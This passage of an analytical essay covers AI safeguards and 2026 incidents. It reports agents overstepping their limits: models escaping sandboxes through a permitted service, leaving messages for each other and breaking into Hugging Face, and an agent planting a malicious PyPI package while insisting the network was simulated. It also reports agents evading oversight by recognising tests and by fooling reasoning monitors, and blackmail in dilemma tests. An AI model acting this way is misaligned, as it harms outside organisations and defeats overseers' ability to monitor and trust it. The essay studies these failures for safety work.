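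One reason is commercial. Tesla sells cars to individuals, and few people would pay for one that drives itself only in parts of Phoenix. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called self-driving that depends on maps brittle, because roads can change after they are mapped. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* reports that Musk also objects to Waymo's use of several kinds of sensor, because their readings can conflict and so add risk. The usual argument for improving the model underlies these reasons. A system that can really drive will manage in a town that is new to it, and each improvement reaches every car.

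Waymo has no one in the car to catch a mistake, so it wants to understand a place before it drives there. Its engineers can study how a city's rain, junctions and cyclists affect the software, and exclude whatever the software handles badly.

Tesla's and Waymo's approaches have moved closer together. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that Tesla is now building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking. Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service, which has covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about two million miles), less than 1% of Waymo's distance. At the human crash rates in Waymo's comparison, people driving two million miles would have about 0.5 serious crashes and about eight crashes with any injury. Tesla could therefore learn almost nothing about serious crashes even from a perfect record, but it could already learn something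 about crashes with any injury.

Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars next year, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). Its huge number of supervised miles is weaker evidence that the software can drive alone than it seems, because those miles measure the software and an alert driver together. Better evidence would show what would have happened each time the driver took over if the driver had not.

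### When a restriction and a model fail together

Combining a restriction with a well-trained model ought to be safer than relying on either alone, and how much safer depends on how often they fail at the same time. The chance that both fail is the chance that the restriction fails, multiplied by the chance that the model misbehaves when the restriction has failed.

Suppose the restriction fails 1% of the time and the model misbehaves 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen together in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases. If the model instead misbehaves in half the cases where the restriction has failed, both happen together in 1% × 50% = 0.5% of cases, which is fifty times as often.

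Testing the restriction and the model separately would not reveal the difference, because each fails 1% of the time in both examples. To detect it, a company has to switch the restriction off somewhere safe and see what the model does. By the rule of three, about 300 such runs without misbehaviour would support a failure rate of 1% or less under those conditions. Showing directly that joint failures happen in fewer than one case in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs.

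One reason failures coincide is that attackers look for cases where every safeguard fails. Whoever wrote the malicious file that got Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents had to fool the model and also find a destination that the traffic filter would allow. Multiplying the rates at which the model and the filter fail by accident is therefore a very poor way to estimate how often such an attacker will succeed.

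A capable model can also cause both failures itself. Anthropic recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models escaped a sealed sandbox during a test by using an unknown vulnerability. The restriction failed because the models attacked it. In such cases, the chance that the model misbehaves, given that the restriction has failed, is close to 100%, so the second layer adds almost nothing.

Sometimes one human mistake undermines both approaches. In the July incidents, the testers wrongly believed the sandbox was offline, which explains the open connection and the misleading prompt.

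Anthropic has since added several layers to such tests. Before each evaluation, testers must verify that the sandbox is sealed and have the model try to break out under close supervision. The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. A monitor watches each run, and in Anthropic's own tests a classifier can block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person. Checking the connection beforehand is the layer most likely to hold when the others fail, because it doesn't rely on a trained model's judgement as the prompt and the classifier do.

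### Open-weight models and other people's restrictions

A restriction protects people only from systems whose operators apply it. The shop can limit its own agent, but it can't control the software that customers use to forge photos of broken vases. If a forger runs an open-weight image model on a laptop, no company sees the request or has an account it can close.

Good behaviour that a developer trained into an open-weight model is easy to remove with further training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with almost any harmful request. They used OpenAI's training service, where the company could at least inspect the examples, whereas nobody can inspect the training people do on their own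 computers.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data makes a model harder to retrain for misuse, because someone has to teach it that knowledge rather than just remove a refusal. This suits only knowledge that few people need for good purposes.

Releasing a model's parameters also rules out expanding its use in stages. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

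### Pacing or banning more capable AI

Some people conclude that the only reliable limit is on how capable AI becomes, or how fast. In August 2026 Anthropic called for coordinated pacing, as distinct from one company slowing down alone. After the July incidents Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. The fear of falling behind competitors discourages a company from doing more than this alone. Anthropic therefore wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that covers the whole industry. Making it lawful is difficult because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. It also has to be verifiable, because no company will slow down for long based on a promise it can't check.

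On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. This would apply staged widening to a whole industry, with the limit set on capability rather than on roads or refund amounts. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

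They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives every correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. Anyone with access to the model can calculate this single number with little compute.

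Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which models learn to cheat. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could still make its model more capable.

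The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would go further. It has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. For people who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a ban has an advantage over a limit that companies can negotiate upwards. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill's wording would cover systems people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

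The main objection to all these plans is that they don't cover every developer, which is the weakness they are supposed to fix. An agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and an American law doesn't bind a developer in China. Supporters answer that training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and which only a few countries can build, so a handful of governments could enforce a limit if they wanted to. That seems right for the next generation of models, but a limit on training doesn't affect models people have already downloaded, and it gets harder to enforce as the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls.

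### Making society harder to hurt

Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new tool. They also expect people to keep control of it through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and least privilege. They think trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands is fragile, since it fails as soon as one model leaks or one outsider catches up. It may also make things worse, because a flaw in one model would affect everybody if everyone depended on the same few.

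They would put the effort into resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whoever causes it. This extends their argument about phishing, that the protection comes from the email scanner, whichever model wrote the email. Software companies can use AI to find flaws in their own programs before attackers do. Governments can require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and fund research into defences. Much of this would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped, and it works against open-weight models as well as the ones companies control. For the shop, it might mean using a delivery firm that photographs each parcel at the door, which would give the shop evidence against a forged picture of a broken vase.

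The strongest reply is that defenders have to protect everything, and may have to do it faster than institutions usually move. Anthropic's experience supports this. In April 2026 it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met their goals by early summer, but Anthropic still overlooked the tests that outside companies ran on its models, where the July incidents happened. A hospital or a water company has far fewer engineers to move, and may not know that it needs to move them.

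Advocates of pacing can cite this in support of their plan, since slower progress would give the hospital longer to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends heavily on their estimate of how quickly AI will spread. If it takes decades, ordinary institutions can probably adapt as they go. But if attackers adopt new models within weeks while hospitals take years to replace their software, even very good defences may arrive too late.

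## Whether restrictions hold as models grow more capable

By definition, a restriction holds whatever the model tries to do, but real software may not meet that definition. The shop's £50 refund cap is a restriction only if the payment software has no bug that lets a larger refund through, and the newest models are very good at finding bugs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents had acted against outside people or companies during tests of the agents' hacking skills.

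That May, Anthropic's engineers wrote that agents might be a new kind of software, but they still read files, open network connections and start other programs. Mature tools already control all of those actions, and skilled attackers have spent years trying to break those tools. A more persuasive model is no better at escaping a virtual machine, because a virtual machine doesn't respond to persuasion. The model would have to find a flaw that all those attackers missed.

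Some people expect restrictions to fail as models grow more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent more incidents as agents improve. On this view, every large program has undiscovered flaws, and each generation of models will find more of them.

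The two sides disagree less about very simple barriers. A few lines of code that check a refund against a £50 limit may have no flaws, but most useful agents have to connect to programs of around a million lines, which almost certainly have some.

### A sealed sandbox with one permitted service

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with the usual safeguards reduced, in an environment it described as highly isolated (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access but could install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted internally. This was the one service they could reach, and it had its own internet connection for downloading the packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it, got onto the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

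OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to May 26, during training. An internal team saw some of it that month, but the leaders who later had to respond did not learn how significant it was. On July 4 the agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working. The security team closed a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and had rebuilt the service by July 8, but agents regained internet access the same day.

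OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, 54 days after the first access and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in. OpenAI connected the alarm to the break-in on July 20. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

This incident is the best evidence for the view that restrictions will fail as models grow more capable. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, and its engineers' repair held for less than a day. The agents had also found a way to leave each other messages inside the package service, so once one discovered a way out, others could use it.

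But the agents left through the service they had permission to use, without first having to break the sandbox's isolation. The refund agent's payment provider is in a similar position, because the agent has to reach it and the provider runs a lot of code and has its own connections.

### A sandbox with the internet left on

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21, and Anthropic began searching its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

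In each test, Claude had to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Claude got into the real systems of three organisations using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

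In August, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. These included an incident from January, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Irregular had built all the tests involved.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only mildly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time.

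Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident and about three months to notice the earliest of the others, from April. It started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

The sandbox's failure rate depends on how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, so it is not simply six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs were also attempts at the same challenge.

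### Internet access on purpose

AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with these models, so it gave them internet access and switched off their makers' filters. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, without any sandbox failure, agents took 19 actions that nobody had authorized, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project.

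Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour the team had ended every run and isolated the machines. General network monitoring caught the problem, because AISI had nothing monitoring the test itself in real time.

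| Organisation | What kept the agents off the internet | Activity began | Organisation noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A sandbox with one permitted service | May 26 | July 19, after a team saw some signs in late May |
| Anthropic | Nothing, because of a mistake | January | July 24 for three incidents, August for the fourth |
| AISI | Nothing, by choice | July 25 | July 28 |

### Broken, missing and never built

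Only OpenAI's case shows a model using skill to defeat a restriction. Claude needed some skill to break into three companies, but none to leave the sandbox, since a much weaker model could have used the same open connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. At AISI, no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated the tests from the institute's other systems, so the incident provides no evidence about whether those machines would have stopped an attempt.

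Anthropic's case does show that people need to check a restriction before each use. The shop's refund cap could easily fail too. Suppose the code that enforces it reads a field called "amount", and the payment provider renames the field "refund_total". The code then finds no amount and, if it was carelessly written, treats the amount as zero and approves every refund. The shop could guard against this by requesting a £51 refund on a dummy order every morning and after every update, and switching the agent off if the refund goes through.

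A check like that would have missed the hole in OpenAI's sandbox. A tester who tried to open a web page from inside the sandbox would have found it blocked, as intended. To find the hole, the tester would have had to attack the package service about as skilfully as the agents did.

Capability still mattered indirectly at AISI. The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A decision about access can become wrong when the model becomes more capable, even if nobody changes a setting. The shop should therefore reconsider what its agent can reach whenever the supplier replaces the model, even if the new one does better on the old tests.

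### Tests without the usual safeguards

All these models ran with fewer safeguards than their public versions and were instructed to attack something, which refund agents normally aren't. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. Anthropic calculated that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked Anthropic's three main incidents, and that those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

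These figures are good news for ordinary users, but they provide little evidence about how strong the restrictions are. System prompts and classifiers make a model less likely to attack a sandbox, or stop it when it tries, but they don't repair the flaw in the package service. If a company used the same service in a product, the flaw would still be there, though fewer agents would look for it.

AI models also run with reduced safeguards outside tests. Anthropic lets some partners use Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, partly for defensive work, and says it is writing rules for these partners like those it now sets for testers.

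### What the organisations changed

OpenAI is rebuilding its research systems so that breaking into one service does not by itself give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. This addresses the July failure, in which a single service stood between the agents and the outside. OpenAI is also investing in using its own models to continuously attack its isolation, hoping to find flaws before an agent under test does.

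For this work, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

Anthropic's changes mostly address the missing barrier. It now asks for advance checks, trial escapes and live monitors, and it wants every outside cybersecurity test to run offline by default. The only permitted connection should be to the model, with its keys stored outside the sandbox. Anthropic has also moved its own high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation.

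AISI already had detailed network controls on all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cybersecurity tests. These tests previously had internet access by default, but staff will now have to justify it each time. Staff will also check that each task has a solution, because some agents had wrongly concluded that they could finish only by going beyond the test.

All three organisations are adding monitoring that works while a test runs. OpenAI's depends on software that reads the model's written reasoning, and the company now requires this monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate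 may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about these particular agents.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. More worryingly, the monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, which is also a trained model, accepted this mistaken claim. Network logs don't have this weakness, because they record a connection to a real company the same way whatever the agent has written about it.

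### Zero Energy

AISI's latest test gives the clearest comparison between models facing the same defences. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks, and it deliberately planted no way into the hardest, Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had also been through a security review, and AISI wanted to see whether a model could discover an attack by itself.

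AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time.

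GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on the test network took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI had expected the network to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

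The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cybersecurity safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies a success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, but only on this network. If it got in through the same weakness every time, the runs are closer to a single trial than to twelve independent ones.

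Defences that stopped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol every time never stopped a later OpenAI model. A company whose tests showed its network was secure against GPT-5.6 Sol could not have relied on that result a few months later.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests a limit to this. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. The model succeeded in all the simple network attacks and all the exercises on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

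This seems to contradict AISI's result, though the two organisations may have meant different things by a hardened target, and Irregular's may not have included a setup error that helped the model. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evading detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. AISI's network had no security team, so a company that has one may be much better protected than the Zero Energy result suggests, provided its staff respond faster than OpenAI did in July.

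A company network is also easier to attack than a well-built sandbox, because it has many machines, accounts and services, and a mistake in any of them might let an attacker in. For sandboxes, the more relevant skill is finding unknown flaws in software that experts have hardened. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find such flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

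### How far to trust standard isolation software

Anthropic's engineers reported in May that the standard isolation components in their products had held, while parts they had built themselves had failed. Anthropic's review after the July incidents found a similar pattern in recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In those evaluations that used Anthropic's own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find several incorrect settings that models had taken advantage of, though none had led to an outside system being compromised.

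This is evidence for mature isolation, but it comes from Anthropic's account of its own systems, which doesn't give the number of serious attempts to break the isolation. Most people who use Claude ask it to write code or sort documents, so a virtual machine can hold for years without any model having tried hard to break out.

The same May article mentions that Claude models had "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but doesn't describe how. It does explain one way a sound sandbox can fail. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a tired user or a persuasive prompt may get that program to make an exception. Anthropic built the first version of Claude Cowork without such a program, so nothing in the system was allowed to let Claude out.

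The package service that failed in OpenAI's incident was a third-party product, which complicates the advice to prefer standard parts. What a component does probably matters more than who wrote it. The software behind a virtual machine has the fairly narrow job of keeping one system separate from another, whereas a package service handles user accounts, permissions, stored files and downloads from the internet.

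At Hugging Face, the agents also got from one isolated worker process to administrator-level control of several clusters of machines. If they exploited a flaw in the isolation software, that would be strong evidence against the reliability of mature isolation. If they used passwords or permissions that the worker should never have had, the cause would be another wrong setting.

On balance, the 2026 evidence supports isolation with very few openings more strongly than isolation in general. The shop's sandbox has two openings, the order database and the payment provider. Each extra service the agent can reach exposes the shop to that service's unknown flaws, so a convenient connection to the courier's website may weaken security more than it seems to.

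### Counting escapes

METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up their results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That would help distinguish cases where a barrier failed from cases where there was none. But a list of incidents can't show whether barriers are getting weaker, because it leaves out how often models tried to get past them and failed.

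A better test would keep the sandbox fixed and change the model. A company could tell each of its last five models to escape from the same sandbox, give each the same time and computing power, and publish the number of escapes per run. It should count escapes through the virtual machine, through a permitted service and through a wrong setting separately. Companies already do some of this work, such as Anthropic, which has unreleased models attack its isolation software to find and repair weaknesses. Publishing the results after repairing the flaws would give attackers little help.

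Showing that escapes are rare would take many attempts. By the rule of three, 1,000 attempts without an escape would put the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If every run involved an equally determined attempt, a company that ran 141,006 tests could still see about 420 escapes. It would need roughly 423,000 attempts without an escape to show that it should expect no more than one.

The number of escapes per run could also mislead, because runs are not independent. Once OpenAI's agents had found a way out and shared it, others could escape easily, so the rate jumped even though the sandbox hadn't changed. Companies should therefore also report how many different flaws the models found and how much computing it took to find each one. If each new flaw takes more computing to find than the last, engineers are keeping ahead of the models. A repair that lasts less than a day, like OpenAI's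 in July, suggests they are falling behind.

Outsiders would also need to know what the sandbox consisted of. Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandbox products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products, and praises Anthropic's May article as an exception.

If the published figures showed that newer models escape more often through permitted services and wrong settings, but still never through the virtual machine, companies could keep relying on isolation as long as they cut the number of openings and checked the settings every time. If escapes through the virtual machine itself rose with each generation, isolation would work only temporarily against the most capable models. Even then, the shop could use a weaker model, since an agent that handles £38 refunds doesn't need to be able to find unknown flaws in software.

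## Whether good behaviour in tests carries over to new conditions

A sandbox can limit the refund agent to the order database and the payment provider, but the agent still has to decide which claims to pay. Suppose its supplier trained it on thousands of forged photos of broken vases, and a customer then sends a forged letter from a furniture repairer. The agent will probably catch the letter if it learned to compare evidence with the delivery record, but probably not if it only learned what AI-made cracks in porcelain look like.

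Improving the model closes the gap between testing and use only as far as training carries over to situations like this one. Novel requests made up 5% of the shop's total. The shop needed the agent to fail on fewer than about 2.1% of these novel requests, but nobody had sampled them.

People at Anthropic differ on how well training carries over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can improve its conduct in situations very different from those in training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very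 worried about future ones.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a model that behaves well in training has learned a general principle or a habit tied to the situations it was trained on. Nobody can tell which until the model encounters a new situation.

### Ethical advice and near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues used fictional dilemmas as a test. In each, the model works as an agent with a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

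Training the model on about 10,000 near-copies of the test in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text lowered it to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This also brought the rate down to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the revision, the rate was 19%.

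The researchers also ran an automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. A supplier that trained on near-copies would therefore see a much better test score from a model that behaved hardly any better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

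In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But examples of good conduct don't fully determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

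The main weakness of *Teaching Claude Why* is that it only measures whether good behaviour carries over from one kind of artificial test to another. Most of the experiments also used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are much weaker than today's models. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude found training fixes for ten kinds of failure. All the fixes raised scores on the benchmarks they targeted. Fixes that nearly copied the target benchmark did too, so a higher score on that benchmark doesn't by itself show that a fix carries over to new conditions.

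### A score of zero from a model that recognised the test

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on near-copies of the test dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the near-copies.

Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, discusses a 0% misbehaviour score that resulted from this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that when researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Altering a model's internal activity can disturb it in other ways, so 8% may not be its rate in real use either, but the original 0% was clearly too low.

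### Reading a real network as a simulation

In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real network for a test. To reach its target in a hacking exercise, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that firm's live database.

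Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. But during the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing.

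Training may have contributed, because many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 tasks a model has met were simulated. If it then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely to come from a real network than from a simulated one, its estimate that the network is real should rise only to about 9%. But a 9% chance of attacking a real company is ample reason to stop. When Anthropic paused a copy of the run and asked Mythos 5 for its own estimate, Mythos 5 answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%.

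The separate copies had the same training but had not spent hours pursuing the plan, so training alone can't explain why they read the evidence so differently.

Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, adding clearer signs that the network was real. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

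In the replays, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time three turns later. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a short test could badly overestimate how long an agent will follow an instruction. The replays may also have made the model more likely to continue, because each began with a record of it already working towards its plan.

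### Newer models in a simulated version of the incident

To compare models from a fresh start, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that was impossible to solve within the rules. An automated auditor simulated the internet. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into another company's system. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

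Anthropic also gave the models more ordinary programming jobs that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Did severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
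| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both settings, which is good evidence that Anthropic can reduce this behaviour. The improvement over older models is less clear. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The models also rank in very different orders in the two settings. The rank correlation between the columns is zero, although with only eight models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises, which the sandbox results alone gave no reason to expect.

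The biggest weakness of these replications is that they are simulations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that misbehaves only in simulations would do badly in these tests but harm nobody in real use. However, Mythos 5 had already shown that a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation.

The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 real internet access, the model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The institute used a different task and counted different actions, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the replication's 82% as a forecast.

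### Two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within the rules and that had mixed signs of being real or simulated.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included early forms of tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. The second version's training left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

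Anthropic later gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The result supports improving the model, since better training would probably have helped. It is less encouraging about testing, because Anthropic couldn't tell from the tests it had when it chose between the two versions how much the choice mattered.

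On the same scale, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Anthropic built the 12 scenarios from situations where Mythos 5 and other models had shown biased reasoning, so newer models may look better partly because the scenarios weren't based on their own failures.

Auditors may also find it harder to tell why a model behaved well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model avoids harm in a test because it has recognised the test, its written reasoning may no longer show this.

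### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

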